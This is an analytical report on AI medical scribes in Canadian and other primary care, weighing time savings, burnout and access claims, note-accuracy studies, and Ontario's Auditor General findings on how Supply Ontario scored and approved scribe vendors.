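| Toronto measure | Saved per visit | Saved over 25 visits |
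|---|---|---|
| Typing, handwriting and pasting | 228 seconds | 95 minutes |
| Typing during the visit, plus everything after the conversation | 140 seconds | 58 minutes |
| The whole visit | 62 seconds | 26 minutes |

Only the last row estimates how much shorter the day would be, and it is the least certain, since scaling up its interval gives a range from 93 minutes saved to 41 minutes lost. The other rows include typing that overlapped with the conversation, so physicians would not necessarily go home earlier without it. The 26 minutes in the last row happen to match the 26.9 minutes for primary care in the *JAMA* study, but that figure counts documentation time in the EMR, not the length of visits.

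The simulation's figure is 95 minutes, compared with 16 in the logs used by the *JAMA* study, or 27 for primary care. A good part of the gap exists because the studies count different things. Logs include at least some of the time spent reading the draft, so the 58-minute figure is the fairer comparison.

How often clinicians used the scribe explains much of the remaining gap. Chicago clinicians used it in 48.3% of visits. If it cut documentation time by 40% in those visits and had no effect in the others, the average cut would be about 19%, which is within the interval around the observed 15.9%. If it cut time by 69% in those visits, as in Toronto, the average cut would be 33%, well outside that interval.

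These two reasons do not fully explain the *JAMA* results. By the same reasoning, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits should have saved at least 20%, but they saved about 16%, with an interval of roughly 14% to 18%. The saving in each scribe visit must also have been smaller than in Toronto.

Existing shortcuts are a likely reason. None of these studies measured their effect separately, but the scribe does seem to save less time for doctors who already have templates, dictation or an assistant. The Toronto physicians typed every note in full, and the scribe cut that work by 69%. Sossong and colleagues cite an emergency medicine simulation in which editing an AI note took 75 seconds and dictating one took 125, a cut of about 40%. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that emergency physicians spent more time in notes after they switched from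 human scribes to AI. The three studies measured different things, so the exact percentages are not comparable.

The time saved also depends on the mix of patients. Adopters in primary care saved almost four times as many minutes as those in surgical specialties. In the emergency department, the scribe saved 110 seconds in telemedicine visits, where the conversation is most of the visit, and 69 seconds for patients in the main beds. The Toronto cases were all primary care conversations, which may have increased the measured savings.

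The Toronto physicians were also volunteers, so self-selection cannot explain why the logs show less time saved. Self-selection probably raises the savings measured in the logs, because adopters in the *JAMA* study already spent more time on documentation than non-adopters, and the most frequent users spent the most. Doctors who declined a scribe might well have saved less than 16 minutes a day with one.

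## What doctors report about time, burnout and access to care

Doctors often estimate that AI scribes save them more time than EMR logs show. Family physicians and nurse practitioners in the Ontario field trial reported saving just over three hours a week. The largest log study found a saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about an hour and 20 minutes over five full clinic days. Logs are more reliable than estimates from memory, but they cannot record whether a doctor feels less tired or would pay for the software.

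### The Ontario field trial

Of the 152 providers with complete data, 128 were family physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners. More than half had practised for over ten years, and about two-thirds served cities or suburbs.

Participants used a scribe in 17,415 visits between March and July 2024, including 4,847 with the first of the three products, 5,876 with the second and 6,692 with the third. The differences were not statistically significant, but the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation suggests that easier sign-in and a friendlier interface may account for them.

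Providers estimated their weekly hours in one survey before they got the scribe and another afterwards.

| Type of work | Before (hours) | After (hours) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 36.9 | 34.7 | .069 |
| Administrative tasks | 14.3 | 11.0 | below .05 |
| Administrative tasks after hours | 9.4 | 6.4 | below .05 |
| Other duties | 5.1 | 5.3 | .305 |

The Centre reports an overall saving of just over three hours, so the administrative total presumably includes the after-hours work. If so, nearly all of the saving came in the evenings and at weekends.

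Administrative work fell by 23%, and the after-hours part of it fell by 32%. OntarioMD announced a much larger reduction, "70% to 90% less time on paperwork", and CKOM repeated that range alongside a saving of three to four hours a week. Those two figures are consistent only if a doctor started with about three to six hours of paperwork a week, but these providers reported 14.3 hours. The 70% to 90% range probably describes visit notes alone.

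In the second survey, 75.7% of providers reported a lower cognitive load during visits, 68.4% reported a lighter administrative burden and 55.3% reported less stress or burnout. About half (49.3%) said they had more time for their personal lives, and 82.3% wanted to keep using a scribe. The team also interviewed 11 providers, some of whom said the main benefit was finishing their notes on time. One physician had sometimes completed a note and the billing weeks or months after the visit, and now did both straight away.

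The team interviewed only six patients, all of whom had had at least one visit with a scribe. Many said their provider typed less, faced them more, asked more about their well-being and explained findings more fully. Some saw no change in the relationship, and a few were uncomfortable with having sensitive subjects such as money recorded. The six mostly trusted providers they had known for years, so their views are weak evidence of how a new patient at a walk-in clinic would react.

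Participants got their licences free. Vendors normally charged $135 to $400 a month for unlimited use, which was more than most participants would pay.

| Most the provider would pay per month | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Up to $50 | 37.5% |
| Up to $100 | 32.2% |
| More than $100 | 6.6% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the reported savings. Three hours a week is about 13 hours a month, so a doctor who would pay no more than $100 a month values each saved hour at less than $8. Many providers may have saved less time than they reported. They may also have named a low price in the hope that the government would pay. Some, particularly in community health centres and nurse practitioner-led clinics, said they could not afford a licence without a subsidy.

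Prices have since come down. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* gives an annual licence price of $800 to $2,028 (about $67 to $169 a month) for products in Canada Health Infoway's national program.

### Checking the three hours against the visits

The trial had no comparison group, so the fall in administrative work could have other causes. It ran from late winter into summer, when some clinics are quieter. Doctors also spent 2.2 fewer hours a week on patient care. If administrative work rises and falls in proportion to patient care, it would have dropped by about 0.9 hours without any scribe, roughly a quarter of the reported saving. But the fall in patient care hours was not statistically significant, and the scribe could have caused it by shortening visits.

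The number of visits raises a bigger doubt. Over the trial's nearly 16 weeks, providers averaged only about 7.3 scribed visits a week. If the scribe was responsible for the whole saving, then:

3 hours × 60 / 7.3 visits = about 25 minutes saved per scribed visit

A visit in the Toronto simulation took about 15 minutes, and the scribe cut typing time by less than four minutes. At that rate, a physician with seven visits a week would save less than half an hour. Saving three hours a week would take about 47 visits.

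Uneven use could explain part of the gap. Providers needed time to get started, and some may have answered the second survey with a recent week in mind, when they had many more than seven scribed visits. But to reach 47 visits a week, the average provider would have had to complete all of the trial's visits in about two and a half weeks. That does not fit well with the 85.5% who reported using the scribe daily or several times a week. Differences between heavy and light users do not explain the gap either, because the calculation divides total hours saved by total visits.

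Late notes, which the simulation ruled out, may also account for some of the 25 minutes per visit. Some providers also used the scribe for other documents, such as patient handouts (14.5%). These still seem unlikely to add up to the full 25 minutes.

Recall error is the most likely explanation for the rest. Random mistakes would largely cancel out across 152 people, leaving any bias they shared. They were volunteers who wanted less paperwork and had just received a free tool that most of them liked. If they felt less tired in the evening, they may have remembered the evening's work as shorter than it was. Clinicians in the Hawaii study by Harvey and colleagues also reported far larger time savings than their logs recorded.

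The Centre acknowledges that the self-reported hours are a limitation and calls for direct observation in real clinics. It also argues that three and a half months was too short for providers to learn all of a scribe's functions, so its results may underestimate the benefit. This is possible, and more practice would increase the saving in later months, but it would not explain how providers saved 25 minutes a visit in the first few months.

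### Later surveys

Newer Canadian figures are easier to believe. In 2025 Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded digital health agency, began giving primary care clinicians free one-year AI scribe licences, and 12,019 had enrolled by February 2026. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation assessed this program too. After six months, survey respondents reported saving 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly one hour after hours, according to Canada Health Infoway (2026).

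In February 2026, clinicians in the program used a scribe in more than 1.22 million visits, and about 7,400 clinicians used one at least ten times that month. That is roughly 41 visits a week for each active user, so a saving of about two hours a week is about three minutes per visit.

Two hours a week is about 25 minutes per working day, close to the 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours that Rotenstein and colleagues found for primary care in American logs. The match may be partly luck, because clinicians who liked the scribe were probably more willing to answer the survey. Only about 60% of enrolled clinicians were using a scribe at least ten times a month, though some may have just joined.

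Clinicians in the program also finished their notes sooner. The share completed on the day of the visit rose from 55.9% to nearly 75%, and the share of delayed notes fell from 9.8% to under 3%.

Doctors of BC's *AI Scribes Burden Pilot* describes a smaller test in British Columbia that followed 32 physicians for six weeks. Family doctors estimated that they saved 2.7 hours a week, including 2.1 hours outside regular working hours. Doctors of BC calculates that a family doctor with 100 appointments a week could save up to 5.7 hours, or about 3.4 minutes per appointment, by using the scribe as much as possible.

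| Source | Reported saving per week | Scribed visits per week | Saving per scribed visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario field trial | 3 hours | 7 | 25 minutes |
| Infoway program | About 2 hours | 41 | 3 minutes |
| British Columbia pilot, maximum use | 5.7 hours | 100 | 3.4 minutes |
| Toronto simulation, typing, handwriting and pasting | Not applicable | Not applicable | 3.8 minutes |

The figures from the two later programs are much closer to the simulation's than the field trial's are, even though the simulation and the field trial belonged to the same project. The exact minutes are only a rough guide, because the simulation's broader measure, which includes waiting and reading, gives a saving of only 2.3 minutes, and the British Columbia figure is a projection.

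The most widely cited Canadian figure, from a survey by the Canadian Medical Association and CFIB, is larger. Physicians already using AI reported saving an average of 64 minutes a day, or about five hours a week, according to the College of Family Physicians of Canada. Yet physicians in that survey reported an average of only 9.1 hours of paperwork a week. AI users may have started with far more paperwork than their colleagues, or they may have counted savings on other work. The College cautions that the data from primary care are largely self-reported.

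The C.D. Howe Institute's *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork* contrasts Canada's preliminary reports with more rigorous studies, which found savings of 7 to 22 minutes a day. It also cites a result from the Permanente Medical Group in the United States, where scribes saved more than 15,700 hours over a year, an average of a little over two hours for each of the group's 7,260 physicians.

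Vendors report larger savings. Heidi, which sells a scribe, found an average saving of 13 minutes per visit in pilots with 333 clinicians and 111,770 visits, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). Physicians in the Toronto simulation spent five and a half minutes documenting a visit without a scribe, so no software could have saved them 13 minutes.

British general practitioners who use AI scribes report a smaller effect. For *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe, mostly Heidi's. Among these users, 30% said the scribe had greatly reduced their documentation time, 50% said it had slightly reduced it, 13% saw no change, and 8% spent more time than before. Seventy percent reported a lower cognitive workload.

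The survey did not ask users to estimate hours, which avoids some of the recall problem but leaves "slightly" open to interpretation. Blease and colleagues recruited through an online network for doctors, so their sample may include too many who are comfortable with technology. They also warn that early adopters may judge a new tool too kindly, which would affect the Canadian surveys as well.

### Burnout and the Toronto headline

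In September 2026 the University of Toronto's main news page covered the simulation under the headline "AI scribes could reduce physicians' administrative burden, help ease burnout". Murray and colleagues did not measure burnout. The word "could" makes the headline a prediction, but a reader might easily conclude that the study had found less burnout.

In Ontario's field trial, 55.3% of providers reported less stress or burnout. That could mean anything from a slightly calmer month to recovery from exhaustion. The Centre's report gives no burnout scores from before and after the trial, so readers can't tell how much anyone improved.

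Burnout figures also vary widely depending on the question asked. The Centre's report puts burnout among Ontario's primary care providers at more than 70%. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *New survey shows rising strain among family physicians compared to international peers* (2026) reports that 38% of Canadian family doctors had at least one symptom of burnout in 2025. Part of that gap may be a real change, but different questions probably account for much of it. Researchers testing whether scribes reduce burnout therefore need to ask the same people the same questions before and after they start using scribes, and preferably ask a comparison group too.

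The British survey cannot show whether scribes affect burnout, because Blease and colleagues asked only scribe users about it, and only once. Twenty-seven percent of those users described themselves as burning out or worse. That percentage could be lower than it was before they got a scribe, or higher than among non-users if the most exhausted doctors were the first to try one.

Burnout scores improved in the randomized trials at both UCLA and Wisconsin. These trials are better evidence than the simulation, and they are why the headline's prediction is reasonable.

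How a scribe would ease burnout is less clear. Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham, says the modest time savings probably don't fully explain the changes in burnout, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes promised to reduce EHR burden*. McGill University notes that some studies found no measurable improvement in burnout even when documentation became faster.

Specialists in the British Columbia pilot saved no time during its six weeks, but all participants reported less mental fatigue. As with DAX at UCLA, clinicians seem to find the work easier even when it takes just as long. If so, the time a scribe saves is a poor measure of how much it helps tired doctors.

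A scribe also leaves many causes of burnout in place. In the Canadian Medical Association and CFIB survey, 90% of physicians linked unnecessary administrative work to burnout. CFIB reports that 76% blamed insurance companies for such work and 59% blamed government forms. A better visit note may make a disability form quicker to complete, but someone still has to fill it out.

### Saved time and access to a doctor

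Many Canadians have no regular family doctor. In British Columbia, one in five people lack one, according to Daily Hive's *B.C. doctors losing millions of hours to paperwork*. Supporters of AI scribes hope that doctors with less paperwork will see more patients.

The Ontario Medical Association's *Less typing, more focus on patient care* (November 2026) presents AI tools as a way for doctors to spend less time on administration and more on patients. OntarioMD, the association's subsidiary, had said after the field trial that 79% of clinicians could spend more time on patient care, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI scribe technology reduces paperwork for healthcare professionals*. In the same article, health minister Sylvia Jones says that scribes and other government initiatives will together save physicians up to 95,000 hours a year. The College of Family Physicians of Canada calculates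 that a doctor could use the 64 minutes saved each day to see four more patients.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute, published the opposing case, *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, on 4 December 2026. In it, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that saving time is not the same as improving access to care, and warn that scribes could deepen inequality.

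The field trial offers little evidence that AI scribes improve access to care. Reportedly, 79% of participants could spend more time on patient care, but the average time they reported spending on it fell from 36.9 to 34.7 hours a week. Both could be true if doctors gave patients more attention in fewer hours, and patient care rose slightly as a share of the working week, from about 66% to 68%. But doctors who spend fewer hours with patients are unlikely to be taking on many new ones.

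When the Canadian Medical Association and CFIB asked physicians what they would do if their administrative burden fell, 79% said they would improve their work-life balance, 44% said they would spend more time with existing patients, and 43% said they would take on new ones. Canadian Healthcare Network concludes from the same survey that most of the saved time will go to physicians' well-being rather than to increasing the system's capacity. Still, if even half of the doctors who said they would take on new patients did so, some people would find a family doctor sooner.

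Saving 64 minutes a day would make room for four more patients a day at 16 minutes each, a realistic length for a visit, but only if all 64 minutes fall within clinic hours. Doctors in the field trial and the British Columbia pilot reported that most of the time they saved was in the evening or at weekends. Clinicians in the Infoway program saved 1.11 hours a week during working hours, enough for about four more patients a week, or 4% more for a doctor with 100 weekly appointments.

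Actual visits may rise by less. Rotenstein and colleagues found no clear increase in weekly visits among American primary care clinicians who adopted a scribe. Canadian doctors work under different payment rules and might respond differently, but there is little evidence so far that they do.

National totals overstate how much time AI scribes could save. The minister's 95,000 hours would equal three hours a week for about 600 doctors, and scribes are only one of the initiatives included in that total. CFIB's estimate that less red tape would free the equivalent of 9,000 full-time physicians assumes that Canada eliminates all 20 million hours of unnecessary administrative work a year. Much of that work is forms and referrals, so a scribe that drafts visit notes would eliminate only a small part of it.

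The best argument that scribes could improve access is that they might keep doctors from leaving practice. More than half of the physicians in the CFIB survey plan to cut their hours because of administrative work, and 25% are considering early retirement. Retaining one doctor who has 100 appointments a week provides as many appointments as having 25 doctors each add four a week.

A family physician in the Ontario trial, who had always had notes to catch up on for more than 20 years, had decided to practise for at least another ten. One British general practitioner told Blease and colleagues that they would probably leave the National Health Service if they lost their AI scribe. These are two people's intentions, and it would take years of employment records to show whether doctors with scribes stay longer.

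Cost could also make access less equal, as Pettigrew and Longhurst fear. Some of the Ontario clinics that said they could not afford a licence were community health centres, which often serve people who have trouble getting care elsewhere. Infoway's free licences last one year, and the College of Family Physicians of Canada points out that no support is offered after that. In Britain, general practitioners who used a scribe were less likely than other respondents to work in small practices.

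The evidence so far supports Pettigrew and Longhurst's view that saved time has not led to better access. The Ontario Medical Association's promise of more focus on the patient has better support. In British Columbia, 78% of the patients surveyed said their doctor was able to pay them more attention, and Glauser describes a Toronto geriatrician who could look up from the laptop and make eye contact.

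Governments should therefore not count on AI scribes to shorten the wait for a family doctor. This is a weak reason for a patient to refuse a scribe, though, because refusing would not shorten the wait either. The patient's decision depends more on the accuracy of the notes and the privacy of the recordings.

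## How accurate the notes are, and what Ontario's auditor found

An error in a scribe's draft stays in the patient's chart unless the physician spends time finding and correcting it. Enough corrections can use up the time the scribe saved.

In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians called the drafts accurate and detailed, while others found so many errors that editing sometimes offset the time saved. If an error stays in the chart, a clinician may later renew a drug the patient never took, or skip a question that the note seems to answer.

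### Types of error

The examples below come from two sources. Ha and colleagues compared six scribes for the Ontario project, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the province's own tests.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The note contains something nobody said or did | "No masses found", when nobody had mentioned masses |
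| Omission | The note lacks relevant content from the visit | No mention of new social history that bears on the illness |
| Wrong information | The note contradicts the conversation | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Generalization | The note uses a vaguer term than the speaker did | "Fracture" for a Colles fracture, a break near the wrist |
| Wrong speaker | The note attributes a statement to the wrong person | A third person's remark appears as the patient's |
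| Wrong section | The note has the right content in the wrong place | Entries under Objective with no physical examination |

One scribe turned the Colles fracture into a "dog fracture", presumably because the software mistook "Colles" for "collie". Any physician would notice that error, but a false "no masses found" is easier to miss and more dangerous, since the next doctor may assume that somebody checked for masses.

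Omissions are even harder to catch. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, points out in The Hospitalist that a note with something missing still reads coherently. To spot the gap, the physician has to remember what the patient said.

### Six scribes and four recordings

To compare the six products, four members of the Toronto team, including Ha and Murray, used four recordings from the examination website of the College of Family Physicians of Canada. Each recording had a word-for-word transcript and a SOAP note written by physicians, which the team used as a benchmark.

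The team rated the AI notes as poor, good or excellent on seven qualities, including accuracy, completeness, organization and conciseness. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a fifth member available to decide if that failed. Family physicians then reviewed the ratings.

| Scribe | Overall rating of notes | Three or more speakers | Omissions | Generalizations | Wrong section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
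| 1 | Excellent | Good | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Excellent | Poor | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Excellent | Good | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Good | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Good | Poor | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | Good | Good | Yes | Yes | No |

"Yes" means the team saw the error at least once. The article does not count errors, so a scribe that left out one fact gets the same "Yes" as one that left out twenty. Omission was the only type of error all six scribes made. The missing content most often concerned the history of the current illness or the patient's social history or lifestyle.

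The team was fairly lenient about some omissions. Scribes 2, 3 and 4 left out relevant information about one patient's diet, and the team accepted this because the information might already be in the chart. In the simulation the charts were almost empty, so a physician would have had to add it.

An "excellent" rating meant that a scribe did well compared with the other five. The three scribes with that rating produced no hallucinations, and the team found no errors in drug names or numbers from any of the six. But two things could have raised the ratings. The raters ran the software themselves, so they knew which product had written each note, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may have trained their products on public recordings like these.

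Three of the six products went on to the simulation with physicians. Ha and colleagues do not explain how the team chose them, but the types of software suggest which ones they were. The simulation used one browser extension and two ordinary browser applications. Scribe 5 was the only extension. Scribe 4 was a desktop program and scribe 6 a mobile app, so the two browser applications would be among scribes 1 to 3. If that is right, the physicians used two scribes whose notes the team had rated excellent and one whose notes it had rated good. The 69.1% cut in documentation time would then describe products that were better than average for their time.

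### AI notes compared with physicians' notes

Physicians make mistakes in their notes too, so an AI scribe's notes are best compared with what a physician would have written. Two studies from April 2026 made that comparison and got opposite results.

Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration tested 11 scribes on recordings of five staged primary care visits. Eighteen clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which ones humans had written. They used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) to give each note 1 to 5 points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination, for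 a total of 10 to 50.

Human notes scored higher in all five cases. The averages for three of them appear in EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*:

| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Doctor and patient wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, seen by a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 |

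In the other two cases the speakers had non-English accents, and the differences were not statistically significant. Across all five cases, the AI notes fell furthest behind in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

The back pain result is much worse than the others. Its average of 20.3 is about 2 out of 5 on each quality, which suggests that many of the scribes failed to follow the conversation at all. Ha and colleagues rated all six of their scribes excellent at ignoring background noise, but their noises, which included typing, shuffling paper and nearby voices, may have been quieter than the noise in Reddy's recording.

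The Australian study, *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found that AI notes were at least as good as doctors' notes. The researchers staged four consultations based on general practice examination cases. Two experienced GPs each saw two patients, played by actors, and typed their own notes in Microsoft Word. Four commercial scribes ran in the background on separate laptops, with external microphones and default settings.

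Three other GPs watched each video and then scored the five notes on the same 50-point scale. They did not know who or what had written each note, or that a human had written one in each set.

| Author of the notes | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe 1 | 40 | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| AI scribe 2 | 32 | 48 | 40 | 40 |
| GPs | 27 | 46 | 40 | 38 |
| AI scribe 4 | 42 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
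| AI scribe 5 | 44 | 48 | 41 | 44 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .071), but the differences in accuracy, thoroughness, succinctness and freedom from hallucination were. These p-values are less reliable than they look because the published test seems to treat all 60 scores as independent, although they come from only four consultations.

The first rater's scores account for much of the gap between the GPs and the higher-scoring AI scribes. Without that rater, the GPs average 43 and the scribes 44 to 46. The raters agreed well on accuracy and thoroughness but poorly on hallucinations.

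The GPs scored second-lowest for freedom from hallucination. The scoring counted anything that a reader could not verify from the conversation, so doctors lost points for writing down what they had worked out or decided silently. One GP wrote that the patient had a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only weight. Another recorded a liver function test after saying only that the patient should have some blood tests. An AI scribe would be wrong to add a blood test that nobody had planned, but this GP was specifying which test to order.

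The two studies probably disagree in large part because the human writers worked under different conditions. Reddy's clinicians wrote from recordings and had no patient to look after. Foo's GPs had to interview a patient, decide on treatment and type at the same time, as the Toronto physicians did in their manual visits. Foo's study is therefore the better guide to whether a scribe's draft is worse than the note it replaces, while Reddy's shows how far the drafts fall short of a careful note, especially when the sound is poor. Reddy's team could not report results for individual products because of its contracts with the vendors.

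*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small comparison from real outpatient appointments, and its results agree with Foo. Raters scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair containing an AI note and a clinician's note from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). With 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

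*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a simulation with deliberately challenging cases, which produce lower scores. The notes were only of moderate quality and scored lower than those from clinics that already used scribes.

The studies by Reddy and Foo scored drafts that clinicians had not corrected. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that researchers have not examined the edited note that would go into the chart. Anderson's 2025 study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Scores for uncorrected drafts don't measure how many of these errors clinicians would remove on review.

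### Psychiatric symptoms in real notes

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, covers 20,302 notes from patients' charts, all from annual primary care visits at two Boston hospital systems between February 2023 and February 2025. The researchers matched four groups of visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics: those with an AI scribe, those with a human scribe, those without a scribe in the same period, and those from before scribes arrived.

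They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, estimate how much information each note contained about six areas of psychiatric symptoms. Notes written with an AI scribe contained more information about all six areas than notes in any other group.

According to the records, however, doctors using an AI scribe were less likely to act on such symptoms. The researchers counted a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant prescription as an intervention. The odds of an intervention were 17% lower with an AI scribe than in unscribed visits in the same period (odds ratio 0.83, interval 0.72 to 0.95). If 20 of every 100 unscribed visits led to an intervention, about 17 of every 100 AI-scribed visits would. Human scribes made no clear difference (0.97, interval 0.85 to 1.11).

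The study had no recordings, so it cannot show which notes were more accurate. A scribe may capture a patient's remark about poor sleep that a busy doctor would have left out. It may also give passing comments too much weight, so that notes would list more symptoms even when there was no more illness to treat. More worryingly, doctors may think less about symptoms they do not write down themselves. Doctors also chose when to use a scribe, and matching may not have removed every difference between the visits.

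### The province's tests

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, runs a list of approved vendors from which Ontario doctors can buy AI scribes at a discount. The arrangement took effect on 27 April 2025. Doctors may also use a product that is not on the list.

As part of a wider audit of AI in the Ontario government, published on 12 May 2026, Auditor General Shelley Spence examined how the agency chose the vendors. Her office reviewed the comments that Supply Ontario's evaluators, medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, had made during the selection. The office did not test any scribes.

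Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes. All 20 vendors that the agency later approved had submitted notes with errors.

| Error in the notes | Vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
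| Mental health issues, or key details about them, missing in both tests | 6 |

Some hallucinations added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others were statements that a patient had anxiety, though the recording contained nothing about it.

These results are worse than the Toronto team's, which included no drug-name errors. One possible reason is that a drug name in one recording was hard to hear or easy to confuse with another. The auditor did not name the drug or say whether the 12 vendors made the same mistake. There were also more approved products than products in the Toronto study, and they were tested on different recordings by different evaluators.

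The mental health results can be true even though AI-scribed notes in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study contained more about psychiatric symptoms, because a scribe can miss important details and still write down more than a hurried doctor would.

### What two recordings per vendor can show

Two recordings were enough to show that the approved products could make serious errors in ordinary visits, and that Supply Ontario knew this when it approved them. The 20 vendors each produced two notes, for a total of 40. Eleven vendors missed key mental health details in one note and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes had this problem. Nine vendors produced a hallucination in one or both notes, so between 9 and 18 notes contained one.

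Two recordings say very little about any one product. If a scribe hallucinates in a share p of visits, and each visit is independent, its chance of producing two clean notes is:

(1 − p)²

A scribe that hallucinates in 30% of visits would have a 49% chance of passing, and one that hallucinates in 10% of visits would have an 81% chance. Supply Ontario would have needed 29 recordings to have a 95% chance of catching the second scribe. So even if the agency had published a passing result, a doctor choosing from the list could not have relied on it.

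The figures also cannot give an error rate for Ontario clinics. Forty notes about two conversations are much less informative than forty notes about forty conversations, because one mumbled word can cause errors in many products' notes. The agency did not have doctors write notes from the same recordings, so the test cannot show whether the scribes did worse than doctors. A count of vendors also gives trivial and dangerous errors equal weight.

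### How Supply Ontario scored the vendors

To be selected, vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored the vendors that had made these declarations.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
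| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| General security controls | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Outside security audit (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
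| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score and presence in Ontario for 30%. Presence included local partnerships, ownership and the location of the vendor's headquarters. Vendors also lost points for requesting changes to the standard contract, a criterion that counted for more than twice as much as accuracy.

To win approval, a vendor needed 371 of 530 points, with no minimum for any criterion. A vendor whose scribe scored zero for accuracy could still pass by earning 73% of the remaining points. Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, so a vendor that scored zero for it would have needed every other point available.

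A province may have good reasons to favour local companies, such as easier support for clinics or keeping public money in Ontario, but Supply Ontario could have done so without giving accuracy such a low weight. It could have set a minimum accuracy score and then preferred Ontario companies among the products that met it.

### Missing documents and demonstrations

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors did not submit any of the outside security reports or certificates that the agency accepted. The agency accepted, for example, a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls protect data as intended. Five vendors did not submit a threat risk assessment, which identifies weaknesses an attacker could use, or a privacy impact assessment, which covers how the company collects, uses and shares personal information.

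The rules let vendors give a date by which they would supply the documents, and all of them declared that they had the necessary paperwork. Missing documents do not prove that a product was insecure, but without them Supply Ontario had little more than the vendors' word on the security of software that records patients talking about their health.

Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page for the vendor list, states that vendors had to provide at least one recognized security certification. In February 2026, Supply Ontario told clinicians in *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) that they could use a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". Neither page indicated that more than half of the vendors had been approved without such a certification.

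The program's fairly strict privacy terms bar vendors from training their models on patient information, even with names removed, except to improve the service for the clinician who supplied it. As in the 2024 project, vendors must also keep data in Canada or give notice if they do not. But the auditor found that evaluators accepted vendors' word on this without asking for evidence.

In a September 2024 breach at an Ontario hospital, an AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff. The hospital had not approved the tool, and the incident happened before the vendor list existed, so it is not evidence against the listed products.

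Supply Ontario checked for bias in a similar way, asking vendors to describe their controls but not requiring test results. A scribe may, for instance, transcribe unfamiliar accents less accurately and so produce worse notes for some groups of patients than for others.

The agency did not watch the scribes work, either. Vendors processed the two recordings on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. A vendor could still have run a recording several times and sent the best result. There is no evidence that any did, but if one did, the error counts would be lower than a doctor should expect in a clinic.

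### Replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for Supply Ontario, replied that the errors arose while the province was testing products and that doctors review the notes, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. CP24 (2026) also quotes him as saying that doctors make any final decisions, such as which drug to prescribe.

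Crawford is right that an error in a test is not an error in a patient's chart, but the purpose of the test was to decide which products doctors could buy with the province's approval, and all 20 passed. The audit did not examine notes from Ontario clinics, so it provides no evidence that the errors stopped once doctors began using the software. Crawford also said scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week, while clinicians in Canada Health Infoway's program reported saving about two.

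Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the audit judged 2024-era software. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he argues that products have improved since then and that the report does not cover current use. This is a fair reason not to treat "12 of 20" as a description of scribes today. But Falk also accepts that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and the criticism of the scoring still applies to newer software, because the scoring would have let an inaccurate product through in any year.

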